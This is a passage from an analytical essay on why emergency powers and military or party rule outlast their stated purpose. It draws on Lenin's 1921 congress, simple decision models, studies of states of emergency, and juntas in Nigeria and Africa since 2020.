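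The Tenth Communist Party Congress was meeting in Moscow at the time. Lenin told the delegates that the country's foreign enemies were much weaker than a year before and could no longer wage a war of intervention. But he said the situation inside Russia was in some respects more dangerous than Denikin and Yudenich, two of the defeated White generals. The country was hungry, industry was in ruins and the peasants were angry. The congress eased economic policy in response to the peasants, but it also tightened political control.

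Lenin had declined in 1917 to guess how long the dictatorship of the proletariat would last. He now said that rebuilding industry would take at least ten years, and that even this was "an extremely short period". He also said that hostile classes would remain for a long time and that the dictatorship would have to last as long as they did.

The congress next turned against dissent among Communists. Shlyapnikov, the former commissar for labour, and Alexandra Kollontai led the Workers' Opposition, which wanted the trade unions to run the economy. Another group, the Democratic Centralists, objected to the concentration of power in the party. Lenin argued in his *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P.* that open White revolt had become hopeless, so the enemy now posed as Communist and exploited disagreements in the party. Robespierre had reasoned similarly after the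 victory at Toulon.

The final text, *On Party Unity* (1921), dissolved every group with its own platform and made expulsion the penalty for disobedience. It still allowed criticism by individuals and promised discussion pamphlets. The party had printed 250,000 copies of the Workers' Opposition platform before the congress, and the delegates elected two of the group's members to the Central Committee. Lenin rejected Riazanov's proposal to forbid elections by platform at future congresses as well. He said that members might face another question as serious as the peace with Germany, and that nobody could take away their right to put it to the whole party.

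Point 7 of Lenin's draft went further by allowing the Central Committee to expel its own members, even though the congress elected them. Expulsion required a two-thirds vote at a joint meeting of the committee, its alternate members and the party's Control Commission, 47 people in all. Lenin conceded that no democratic or centralised party would normally tolerate such a power. He called it an extreme measure for a dangerous situation, asked the congress to keep it secret and said he hoped they would never have to use it. The congress agreed, and the clause remained unpublished until the party's Thirteenth Conference. It did not specify an end date or the conditions under which it would lapse.

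The leadership tried to use this power less than five months later. Shlyapnikov had continued to criticise party policy, and on 9 August 1921 the joint meeting voted on expelling him. According to *On Certain Members of the Former Workers' Opposition* (1922), a resolution of the next party congress, the motion fell one vote short of two-thirds. The meeting then forbade him to criticise the Central Committee's policy outside the committee, and resolved to reconsider his case if he did not change his behaviour.

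## How emergencies are prolonged and threats kept alive

Both the French Convention, which had promised emergency government only "until the peace", and the Bolsheviks tightened their control after they had begun to win. Bad faith may explain part of this. But emergency rule can outlast its cause even when the rulers are honest, because they suffer little of the harm it does and can't easily tell whether they still need it.

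### When to stop

A simple rule describes the choice. Whoever decides will continue the emergency as long as

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the danger returns if the emergency ends, L is the loss if it does, and C is the burden of emergency rule on whoever decides. Suppose L is 100. A public that bears a burden of 10, in wrongful arrests and lost freedoms, will want to end the emergency once p falls below 10 percent. Rulers seldom suffer under their own decrees, and if their burden is only 1, they will wait until p falls below 1 percent. The public and the rulers may therefore agree on how great the danger is and still disagree about whether to end the emergency.

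If p starts at 40 percent and halves every year, the public wants to stop after two years and the rulers after a little more than five. But many dangers don't keep shrinking. If the chance of a serious terrorist attack levels off at 2 percent, these rulers will never stop. And if they gain more from the emergency than they lose, their C is negative and they will continue even when p is zero.

The rule also assumes that emergency powers prevent the entire loss. If they remove only half the risk, the public in this example should stop at 20 percent. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries and found that emergencies generally led to much more repression, and that countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Some of that must be because governments declare emergencies where terrorists are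 already strong, but it is still not what one would hope to see if the powers worked well.

### What a quiet year proves

A catastrophe that a government prevented looks the same as one that was never coming. Suppose an observer initially thinks a conspiracy is as likely to exist as not. If it exists and emergency powers are suppressing it, the chance of a year without an attack might be 95 percent, compared with 100 percent if there is no conspiracy. After five years without an attack, the observer should still put the chance that the conspiracy exists at about 44 percent.

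An observer would learn far more if the emergency ended. If a real conspiracy would then have a 50 percent chance of striking each year, five years without an attack would lower the estimated probability that it exists to about 3 percent. But anyone who takes the conspiracy seriously will call ending the emergency reckless, and might be right.

Outsiders find it even harder to judge the danger, because the rulers hold the secret intelligence. People who doubt the threat might always be missing something, and the rulers can say so without revealing what it is.

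### Threats prolonged, exaggerated and invented

Governments have invented threats, as critics of emergencies often suspect, but they have also exaggerated real ones and kept emergency powers long after a real attack.

France prolonged a state of emergency in response to a real threat, and nobody had to lie about the danger. The government declared the emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande announced that it would end that month. The same evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency again. It ended in November 2017, under Emmanuel Macron, but by then a new law had made several of the powers permanent. Securing Europe, a historical research project, commented that the measures had become the "new normal",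 and asked when any government facing unpredictable attacks could guarantee that it no longer needed them.

The United States exaggerated a real threat in 1942, during its war with Japan. General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, wanted to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the region. He wrote that the absence of any sabotage so far was "a disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage would come. The government removed and confined about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens. In his official report, DeWitt alleged secret signalling to enemy ships, although the FBI and the communications regulator had investigated such claims and found no evidence for them. Government lawyers also did not tell the Supreme Court about a naval intelligence report that only a small share of Japanese Americans posed any risk. The Court upheld the removals in 1944, and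 the government's acting solicitor general admitted the omission in 2011.

Soviet prosecutors invented a threat in 1930, when they tried eight engineers for leading an "Industrial Party" that supposedly sabotaged factories and plotted with France to invade. The party did not exist, and one of the industrialists it had supposedly picked as a future minister had died in 1924. Before the trial, Joseph Stalin told the head of the secret police in a letter to make the supposed invasion plan and its timing a central point of the prisoners' further testimony. Stalin may have believed the plot was real even though he was helping to supply its details.

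A government can also create a real threat. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examines 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments in democracies since 1816, and finds that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to provoke conflict abroad.

### Success as evidence of danger

In July 1928 Stalin told the party's Central Committee that as the country advanced towards socialism, its class enemies would resist harder and the class struggle would sharpen. He was defending the seizure of grain from the peasants. They really were resisting, but he presented their resistance as an instance of a general law. Nikolai Bukharin, the leading opponent of the seizures, replied that under such a law the struggle would grow fiercer with every step forward until, at the gates of socialism, the country would have to start a civil war or starve.

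Lenin had expected the state to wither away as classes disappeared. Stalin argued that the last remnants of the hostile classes would be the most desperate, so the state had to be strongest just before it became unnecessary. In terms of the rule, this means that p rises as the regime succeeds.

The idea is dangerous because no evidence could count against it, though it makes some sense, since a losing side may well take greater risks. In late 1936 Stalin announced that the exploiting classes were gone. A few months later he told the Central Committee that each new success would further embitter their remnants, and that a real saboteur would sometimes do good work to win trust. Bad results at a factory therefore pointed to sabotage, which good results couldn't rule out. The worst of the mass executions followed in 1937 and 1938. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, later complained that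 Stalin had used the theory to justify mass repression when the exploiting classes no longer existed.

### Measuring what emergencies do

A state of emergency is a legal declaration that lets a government suspend some rights and act without the usual consent of parliament or the courts. *State of Emergency*, a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, reports that at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019. Most of these countries were not ruled by a vanguard, so they help to show what happens when more ordinary governments hold these powers.

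Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Democracy ratings came from the Varieties of Democracy project, which surveys more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. Lührmann and Rooney described an earlier version of the study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). That version found 54 cases of serious erosion or breakdown and accounted for differences in economic development and inequality. When serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy later collapsed in 86 percent of cases.

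The 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, it would have a 7 percent chance in an emergency year, and most emergencies would still pass without erosion.

The cause may run the other way, because a democracy that is already failing has more riots and coup attempts, and its leaders are quicker to use emergency powers. Controlling for wealth and inequality doesn't rule this out. Lührmann and Rooney (2019) partly accepted this objection in *When Democracy has a Fever*, where they compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. That version put the increase at 59 percent, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

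Peltz found in *The abuse of emergency provisions* that, in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, democratic decline was associated with emergencies over domestic, man-made events but not with those over natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers alone don't cause the decline. Political crises may harm democracy by themselves, or leaders may find human enemies easier to exploit. Everyone can also see when a flood is over, which must make that kind of emergency harder to prolong. Peltz found less abuse where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

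A disaster can help a ruler who faces few checks on his power. Soon after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, a hurricane struck the country. *State of Emergency* describes how he used the storm as a pretext to seize bank accounts, levy emergency taxes and impose martial law, which helped establish a dictatorship that lasted for decades.

In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) also studied how long countries took to recover from 850 emergencies. A fair share quickly regained their earlier level of civil liberties and institutional quality, but others took very long or may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, which is what the rule predicts if rulers who gain more from an emergency are less willing to end it.

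Legal limits on emergency powers have a mixed record. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful because the government broke the rules when declaring the emergency, exceeded its powers or kept the emergency in force beyond the maximum term. Autocracies did this more often than democracies. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies during the pandemic. The 2022 study also found more violations where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, perhaps because governments facing this extra requirement are more tempted to evade it.

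*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* questions how much emergency powers explain. It argues that politicians often assert a link between terrorism and democratic decline without much theory or evidence. It tentatively concludes that terrorism does most of its damage by speeding the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics.

### Egypt, Syria, Taiwan and El Salvador

| Country | Period | Danger cited | How it ended |
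|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1967–1980 | War with Israel | The government lifted it about a year after the peace treaty |
| Egypt | 1981–2012 | The assassination of President Sadat, then Islamist violence | It expired after the 2011 uprising |
| Syria | 1963–2011 | War with Israel | President Assad lifted it during an uprising |
| Taiwan | 1949–1987 | Invasion by communist China | President Chiang Ching-kuo lifted martial law |
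| El Salvador | Since March 2022 | Criminal gangs | Still in force in December 2026 |

Egypt's long emergency was partly a response to real violence. Islamist militants fought the state through much of the 1990s, and after that revolt died down, bombings in Sinai from 2004 gave the government a new argument for keeping the emergency in place. A later constitution limited emergencies to three months, with one extension. After church bombings in 2017, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi got round the limit by letting each emergency lapse briefly and then declaring another. He stopped doing this in October 2021, and within days parliament had written some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

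Syria's emergency began on the day the Ba'ath party seized power. Syria and Israel remained formally at war, but their front line was mostly quiet after 1974, and for decades the government used the emergency law mainly to detain Syrians. Bashar al-Assad lifted it in April 2011 to calm protests. The next day his security forces shot dozens of protesters dead. By then his power depended so little on the formal emergency that lifting it changed almost nothing.

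The Chinese Nationalists fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing the civil war on the mainland. Legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s kept their seats for four decades, because the government said it couldn't hold new elections there until it had retaken the mainland. When the government ended martial law in 1987, China still claimed the island, so the expected harm from an invasion was probably not much lower than before. But martial law had become harder to maintain. Opponents had founded an illegal party in 1986, and arresting them all would have damaged the government. The United States, which supplied Taiwan's weapons, was pressing for reform, especially after Taiwanese military intelligence had a critic of President Chiang Ching-kuo murdered in California in 1984.

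Taiwan ended its emergency in stages. A new national security law replaced martial law on the main island, while the islands nearest China stayed under military rule until 1992. The "temporary" constitutional provisions of 1948 lasted until 1991, the year the last of the old legislators left. Taiwan held its first direct presidential election in 1996, although China had fired missiles into nearby waters beforehand.

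El Salvador is the hardest of the four to judge, because the country became much safer during its emergency. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) dates the emergency to 27 March 2022, after a wave of killings that left more than 80 people dead. The official count of murders fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024. The count leaves out some deaths, including suspects killed by the security forces, and murders had already been falling for years before 2022. But even if the true figure for 2024 were double the official one, it would be about a fifth of the figure for 2021.

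A minority of Salvadorans has borne the harm. La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) put arrests above 93,000 by September 2026, or roughly one resident in seventy. President Nayib Bukele said in 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Most Salvadorans have gained safety and lost little, and about 85 percent of voters re-elected him that year. The rule can therefore favour continuing the emergency for a majority as well as for a ruler, if other people are the ones imprisoned.

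El Salvador's constitution allows rights to be suspended for 30 days, and a new decree can extend the suspension if the circumstances that caused it continue. The assembly has now approved 57 extensions, the latest running to 27 December 2026. Parada (2026), in *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción*, reports that the assembly used a shortened procedure to approve September's extension after the detection of "gang-linked conduct". The next extension was meant to preserve the results already achieved, according to News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026), so both signs of gang activity and their absence have served as grounds for prolonging the emergency.

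In Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026), El Salvador's vice-president says that the emergency will end "when the people want". That condition is reasonable only if people can hear the case against the emergency, but in 2025 police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer at Cristosal, the country's best-known human rights group, which then moved its staff abroad. The same year the assembly lengthened presidential terms and allowed indefinite re-election. El Mostrador's *Bukele dice que “necesitamos seis años más” en el poder* (2026) reports that President Bukele has accepted candidacy for a third term and says the country needs six more years.

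*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* describes a rule that the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed to stop this kind of routine renewal. The longer an emergency lasts, the larger the parliamentary majority needed to extend it, so an ever smaller minority can end it. The rule works only if enough deputies oppose renewal, and in October 2026, 57 of El Salvador's 60 deputies voted for the extension.

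### Rossiter's case for constitutional dictatorship

The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought that democracies could take exceptional powers and later give them up. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he studied Britain, France, the United States and Weimar Germany, and concluded that a democracy without such powers might not survive a great crisis.

Wartime Britain was a strong case for him. In May 1940 Parliament gave the government sweeping control over people and property, but all the main parties shared power in a coalition and Parliament kept meeting. In July 1945, while Britain was still at war with Japan, voters removed Winston Churchill. However, Britons still had to carry wartime identity cards until 1952. The government abolished the cards after Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman and judges criticised the police for still demanding them.

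Rossiter set eleven conditions for using emergency powers. The most important here is that the people who will use the powers should not decide when the emergency begins or ends. The government should arrange at the start for the emergency to end, take no more power than it needs, make no permanent changes, and include representatives of every group that wants to defend the constitution. Afterwards, the country should return as fully as possible to its earlier way of governing.

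Such a condition can fail even when it is in the constitution, as it did in Weimar Germany. The elected Reichstag could cancel the president's emergency decrees, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag. When it voted to cancel a set of decrees in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued new ones. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* finds that even in 2017 only 15 percent of emergency provisions explicitly forbade dissolving the legislature, and that about 36 percent both set a time limit and required the legislature's approval for an extension. *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions still address how emergencies begin far more than how they end.

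Vanguards usually break Rossiter's most important condition on the first day, because they declare the emergency themselves. His conditions also assume an earlier way of governing that everyone wants to return to, which existed in Britain in 1945 but not in Lenin's Russia.

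## Why stepping down is dangerous, and the record of military caretakers

Fear of reprisal can keep rulers in office after an emergency ends, even if they took power reluctantly and meant to leave. The best evidence comes from soldiers, who have seized power hundreds of times since 1960 and have often promised to give it back. A *junta* is a governing group of military officers who took power by force. A *military caretaker* is a junta that says it will hold power only until civilians can take over.

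### The ruler's choice

Suppose a ruler who leaves office faces punishment with probability r, and one who stays faces overthrow and punishment with probability q. P is the harm the punishment would do him, and b is the benefit of office. Leaving costs him r × P on average, while staying brings him b but costs him q × P. He does better to leave only if

q − r > b / P

If b is 10 and P is 100, the ruler leaves only when q exceeds r by more than 10 percentage points. When r is 5 percent, q must pass 15 percent. If years of repression have raised r to 60 percent, q must pass 70 percent. Repression can therefore trap a ruler, since it may lower the risk of overthrow this year while making it more dangerous to leave at any point.

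Even a caretaker who gains nothing from office (b = 0) will stay if leaving is more dangerous. If he believes that his successors would let a catastrophe happen, he will count preventing it as part of b. If he values that more than his own safety, so that b is larger than P, no threat of overthrow will make him leave.

Harsher punishment hardly changes the decision. Doubling P to 200 lowers the second ruler's threshold only from 70 to 65 percent, while an amnesty that cut r from 60 to 20 percent would lower it to 30 percent.

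In the model, the ruler decides alone. But the police chiefs and officers who carried out his orders have their own reasons to fear a new government, and they may stop him from leaving even when he could retire safely.

### What happens to leaders after office

In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza collected data on how leaders in 188 countries lost power between 1875 and 2004 and what happened to them over the next year.

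| How the leader lost power | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the country's own rules (1,893 cases) | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregularly, usually by force (567 cases) | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removed by a foreign state (72 cases) | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

According to *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008), the difference arises because people who have just taken power by force exile, jail or kill the old ruler to stop him from overthrowing them in the same way. Goemans argues that fear of such an end helps explain why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after they realised they were losing.

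These figures allow a very rough estimate of q. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that 158 of the 308 leaders who came to power irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5 percent of other leaders. If about half of those who seize power eventually lose it by force, and successors punish about 80 percent of them, q is around 40 percent over a whole career.

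The 7 percent rate of punishment after a regular exit is a poor guide to r, because most leaders who leave by the rules were not dictators. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo 2014) provides a better figure. It covers the last ruler before each of 113 transitions to democracy, of whom 19, or 17 percent, suffered exile, prison or death within a year.

On these averages, a typical coup leader would be safer handing over to a democracy than waiting. But many of the rulers who handed over probably had good reason to expect mild treatment. Those with the most to fear tended to stay, so the 17 percent figure leaves out much of the risk they avoided by staying.

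### Why a promise of amnesty is hard to believe

Albertus and Menaldo explain why a ruler may not believe a promise that nobody will punish him if he steps down. His opponents have good reason to promise him safety while he commands the army, but once he leaves, they control the courts and he can no longer make them keep their word. Elections may also bring to power people who never agreed to the deal, as some of Cromwell's old officers found in 1660, when Parliament excluded the men who had tried Charles I from Charles II's pardon.

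Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in 2003 during a civil war and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Three years later, at the request of Liberia's newly elected president, Nigeria gave him up to a war crimes court, which sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Few people will regret that he faced trial, but his case gave other rulers reason to doubt offers of asylum.

An amnesty that rulers write for themselves doesn't always protect them. Argentina's last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, signed one for the armed forces in September 1983. The elected Congress annulled it that December, and in 1985 a court sentenced two former junta members to life in prison.

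A constitution can make the promise more believable. Albertus and Menaldo compared new democracies that kept a constitution written under the dictatorship with those that didn't. In the first group, 5 of 54 outgoing rulers were punished within a year, compared with 14 of 59 in the second. Chile's constitution, for example, gave members of the old regime seats in the Senate for life, let the military choose its own chief, and used an electoral system that favoured the right. Changing such a constitution takes a broad coalition, and any attempt signals to the old rulers' allies that it is time to resist.

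Part of the difference may arise because a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution would have been fairly safe anyway. Albertus and Menaldo tried to allow for this statistically, and the result held. But the protection doesn't always last. General Kenan Evren, who led Turkey's 1980 coup, secured a constitutional ban on prosecuting the coup's leaders. Voters removed it in a 2010 referendum, and four years later a court sentenced Evren, then 96, to life in prison. He counts as unpunished in the data, which cover only the first year after a ruler leaves office.

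An amnesty denies justice to the victims, and a protective constitution limits what voters can change. It is less certain that new democracies gain anything in return. Goemans and colleagues list 56 transitions to democracy since 1974. By their list, democracy later collapsed in 7 of the 17 countries where the old ruler had been punished, and in 7 of the 34 where he had left office unpunished. The numbers are small and include the peaceful break-up of Czechoslovakia as a collapse, and Goemans and colleagues call the difference marginal. Turmoil may also explain the difference, by making countries more likely both to punish their old rulers and to lose their democracy.

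### How often juntas hand over power

Military caretakers can step down more safely than a revolutionary party can, because officers can return to the barracks and keep their careers and weapons. The threat of another coup helps to enforce any amnesty. If the Bolsheviks had given up power in 1918, they would have had no comparable position to return to.

Published figures on how often juntas leave seem to contradict one another, mostly because they count different things.

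| What counts as success | Coups covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A competitive election within five years | 167 coups, 1960–1990 | 25% |
| A competitive election within five years | 43 coups from 1991 | 74% |
| The junta neither takes part nor interferes in the election | 32 cases, 1989–2017 | Half |
| Democracy within two years | Coups against dictatorships, 1990–2015 | 40% |
| A more democratic country two years later | 227 successful coups | 18% |

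The first two rows come from Goemans and Marinov (2011). *Electoral Reversals* counts an election as competitive if it allows opposition and more than one party, and if the ruler's own office is at stake. A junta leader can therefore win a competitive election and stay in power, with no handover. Goemans and Marinov checked for this and found that the coup leader was out of power after about three quarters of the elections. That would mean roughly 56 of every 100 coups after 1991 led within five years to a competitive election that left the coup leader out of office.

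That is close to the third row. In The Conversation in 2023, the political scientist Sebastian Elischer described a study he did with Justin Hoyle. They counted a junta as withdrawing only if it stayed out of the election altogether, which happened in half of the 32 cases. Elischer adds that in many of these withdrawals, officers who wanted to stay might easily have won.

The fourth row leaves out coups against elected governments because soldiers who overthrow a democracy and allow it to return two years later have only repaired damage they did themselves. Since 1990, 40 percent of coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years, up from 14 percent during the Cold War. But half brought in a new dictatorship, and the rest replaced only the leader. Repression usually increased when a new dictatorship took over.

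Even the 40 percent doesn't show that coups help, because some of those dictatorships might have fallen anyway. Comparing each dictatorship's years with and without a recent coup shows no clear effect on democracy after the Cold War. But this method effectively ignores 16 regimes that were too short-lived to ever be more than two years from a coup. Eight of them became democracies, although in four of those cases the coup had overthrown a democracy. Comparing whole countries over time includes these regimes and shows a link between coups and later democracy. By either method, a coup makes a new dictatorship more likely.

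The last row, from Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), compares a country's type of government before the coup with its type two years later. About 41 percent of countries stayed the same and 40 percent became less democratic. The results for recent coups are only slightly better. Oxford University Press' *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy* reports that, in the five years after coups since 1991, countries gained on average less than one point on a 21-point democracy scale.

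These findings are compatible. Since the Cold War, most coups have led to an election, about half of juntas have stayed out of that election, and fewer countries have ended up freer than they were before the coup.

### What a promise is worth

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) found that the share of successful coups against democracies whose leaders promised to restore democracy rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. Bermeo calls these "promissory coups". The soldiers held an election after every promissory coup between 1990 and 2012 except the one in Haiti, though the wait ranged from five months to more than six years. Coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers found acceptable. Political and civil rights improved substantially only in Lesotho.

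The public learns little from a junta's promise of elections when nearly every junta makes one. Suppose half of all juntas mean to leave power, and all of these promise elections, as do 70 percent of the rest. Then 85 percent of juntas make the promise, and hearing it should raise the estimated chance that a junta means to leave from 50 percent to only 59 percent.

Marinov and Goemans (2014), in *Coups and Democracy*, attribute the rise in elections to foreign aid. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries had few donors outside the West, and Western governments began to cut off aid after coups until the country held an election. The countries that depended most on this aid were the first to hold competitive elections. Elischer and Hoyle, however, found that dependence on aid had no noticeable influence on whether juntas withdrew. The most important factor in their cases was whether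 the army as a whole supported the coup, followed by whether civil society could mobilize people against the junta.

Both sides may be right, because donors asked for elections, and a junta can satisfy them by holding one and winning it. The model of leaving office omits this option. A ruler who wins an election keeps the benefits of office and regains aid without risking harm from his successors.

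Niger's soldiers gave up power in 2011, a year after overthrowing President Mamadou Tandja, who had rewritten the constitution to stay in office. Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories following military coups d'état* (2025) recounts that foreign governments pressed the junta to leave quickly, that no junta member stood for president, and that an opposition leader won. But according to Goemans's *A coup for democracy?* (2014), General Salou Djibo held the elections only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

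In Mauritania the army gave up power but kept the ability to take it back, and the handover didn't last. Officers who had seized power in 2005 gave it to an elected president two years later. In 2008 he tried to dismiss four generals, including Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had helped lead the 2005 coup. Abdel Aziz overthrew him, ran for president the next year and won.

### Four promises in Nigeria

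Nigeria's military rulers have promised civilian rule many times, with very different results. Comparing them avoids some of the differences between countries, though Nigeria's politics changed a good deal over these thirty years.

General Yakubu Gowon took power in Nigeria in 1966 and won a civil war that ended in January 1970. That October he promised to hand over to civilians in 1976. In 1974 he called that date unrealistic and withdrew the promise. Fear doesn't explain the reversal very well, because Gowon had treated the defeated side leniently and had less to fear than most military rulers. The danger he had taken power to avert had also passed. But soaring oil revenue had made office more attractive, and he said the politicians had not learned from their mistakes. Other officers overthrew him without bloodshed in July 1975, and he went into exile in Britain.

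His successor, Murtala Muhammed, set 1 October 1979 as the date for civilian rule and published a timetable of stages leading up to it. Soldiers killed Muhammed in a failed coup in February 1976. His deputy, General Olusegun Obasanjo, took over and kept to the timetable. A constituent assembly debated a new constitution, parties formed, and Obasanjo handed power to the elected president, Shehu Shagari, on the promised day.

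In terms of the model, Obasanjo had good reason to leave. Officers had overthrown one of his predecessors and murdered another within seven months, so q was plainly high, and r was low because he had made relatively few enemies. His decision still wasn't automatic, since many rulers in similar danger have jailed their rivals instead. He also didn't stand in the election himself.

The civilian government lasted until another coup at the end of 1983. General Ibrahim Babangida, who took over in 1985, promised to leave office in 1990, then postponed his departure to 1992, to January 1993 and finally to August 1993. He banned many established politicians and created the only two legal parties. The businessman Moshood Abiola apparently won the presidential election in June 1993, but Babangida's government annulled it.

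After weeks of protest, Babangida left office in August and handed power to an unelected interim government, which General Sani Abacha removed in November. In a memoir published in 2025, Babangida accepted that Abiola had won and took responsibility for the annulment, but he blamed officers around Abacha for bringing it about. He has an obvious motive to share the blame, but if his account is even partly true, a ruler's colleagues can prevent a handover that he might have accepted.

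Abacha jailed Abiola, and in 1995 he also jailed Obasanjo over an alleged coup plot, sixteen years after Obasanjo had kept his promise and left office. Obasanjo was thus imprisoned by another general, not by the civilians he had trusted with power. The data on leaders' fates list Obasanjo as unpunished.

Abacha died suddenly in June 1998. General Abdulsalami Abubakar succeeded him, released Obasanjo and other prisoners, and promised to hand over power by 29 May 1999, which he did. Abubakar had ruled for less than a year and had little of his own to answer for. Many officers trusted the new president, Obasanjo, because he was a former general. When Obasanjo's government set up a commission on past abuses, Babangida and Abubakar refused to appear and were not punished. Nigeria has had elected presidents ever since, perhaps partly because its former military rulers could retire in comfort.

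### African coups since 2020

By December 2026, none of the juntas that had taken power in Africa since 2020 had handed it to an elected civilian. The table lists the main cases.

| Country and latest coup | What the junta promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, May 2021 | Elections in February 2022 | Repeated delays; in 2025 an appointed legislature gave Assimi Goïta a five-year term, renewable without an election |
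| Chad, April 2021 | An 18-month transition | A two-year extension; Mahamat Déby won the presidency in May 2024 |
| Guinea, September 2021 | Civilian rule by the end of 2024 | Mamady Doumbouya won the presidency in December 2025 |
| Sudan, October 2021 | Elections in July 2023 | Civil war from April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Elections by mid-2024 | An extension to 2029 |
| Niger, July 2023 | A transition of at most three years | In 2025 Abdourahamane Tchiani took a five-year term, renewable without an election |
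| Gabon, August 2023 | A two-year transition | Brice Oligui Nguema won the presidency in April 2025 |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Elections within two years | Not yet due |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | A one-year transition | A delay until November 2028 |

Chad, Guinea and Gabon all held presidential elections within five years of their coups. All three would probably count as successes under Goemans and Marinov's definition but as failures under Elischer's. Gabon voted four months early, and Oligui Nguema won about 95 percent of the vote. He was popular for having ended more than half a century of rule by the Bongo family, but he also controlled the state and faced weak opponents, so he didn't need to fear an election. In Guinea, the junta's original charter barred its members from standing, but a new constitution dropped the ban in 2025. Doumbouya then won about 87 percent of the vote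 while his strongest rivals were in exile or barred from running.

In Mali, Goïta first shared power with a civilian interim president, then overthrew him in May 2021. *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa* notes that he has since broken several promises to hold elections. Burkina Faso's military ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, has stopped promising them. According to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (2026), he said in April 2026 that people should "forget about the question of democracy" because "democracy isn't for us". The Bolsheviks similarly came to defend press censorship, an emergency measure, as right in principle.

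The theory that aid produces elections can explain much of this, but it always depended on poor countries having no other source of support, which is no longer true. Russia has sent fighters to Mali, and in January 2025 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, which had imposed sanctions on juntas to force elections. Foreign pressure may also backfire. *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* (Thyne, 2020) finds that coup leaders who meet condemnation abroad tend to become more authoritarian to survive. In the model's terms, sanctions can raise q by leaving a junta short of money to pay its soldiers, but threats of prosecution raise r as well.

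Elischer's explanation also fits several cases. Jihadist insurgents threatened the state in Mali and Burkina Faso, so the army as a whole had a reason to support the coup and stay in power. In 2023 Elischer thought a return to civilian rule was unlikely in Mali, Burkina Faso, Chad and Sudan, which has proved correct so far. Elischer was less sure about Guinea and Niger, where only part of the army had carried out the coup. The coup leaders there have also stayed in power, which suggests that a junta can win over the rest of the army after taking power.

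Guinea-Bissau had a better precedent than most for military rulers stepping down. After a 2012 coup, soldiers allowed an election in 2014, and the coup's leader publicly saluted the winner. In November 2025 soldiers seized power again, three days after an election and before officials had announced the result. allAfrica's *Un an après le putsch, la transition militaire s'éternise* (2026) reports that General Horta Inta-a, whom they made president, promised to return power to civilians after a year, and that repression of the political parties followed.

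On 26 November 2026, exactly a year after the coup, Inta-a postponed the elections due that December to 26 November 2028. allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Junta Delays Presidential Vote for 2 Years* (2026) quotes his explanation that the country lacked the "technical, material and financial conditions" for a vote. The junta had a year to raise the money and prepare, though Guinea-Bissau is very poor and poor countries do struggle to pay for elections. The junta will also judge whether conditions are good enough in 2028.

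## Who rises inside a vanguard: oligarchy, purges and successors

The leaders who promise that a vanguard will give up power may no longer be in charge years later, when it is supposed to do so. Some successors inherit the position, as Richard Cromwell did, but most have to win it.

Three processes can leave the wrong people in power. Organisations tend to concentrate decisions in a few people, even when nobody is especially ambitious. Competition for those few positions may favour the ruthless, and power may change the people who hold it.

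### How servants of a party become its masters

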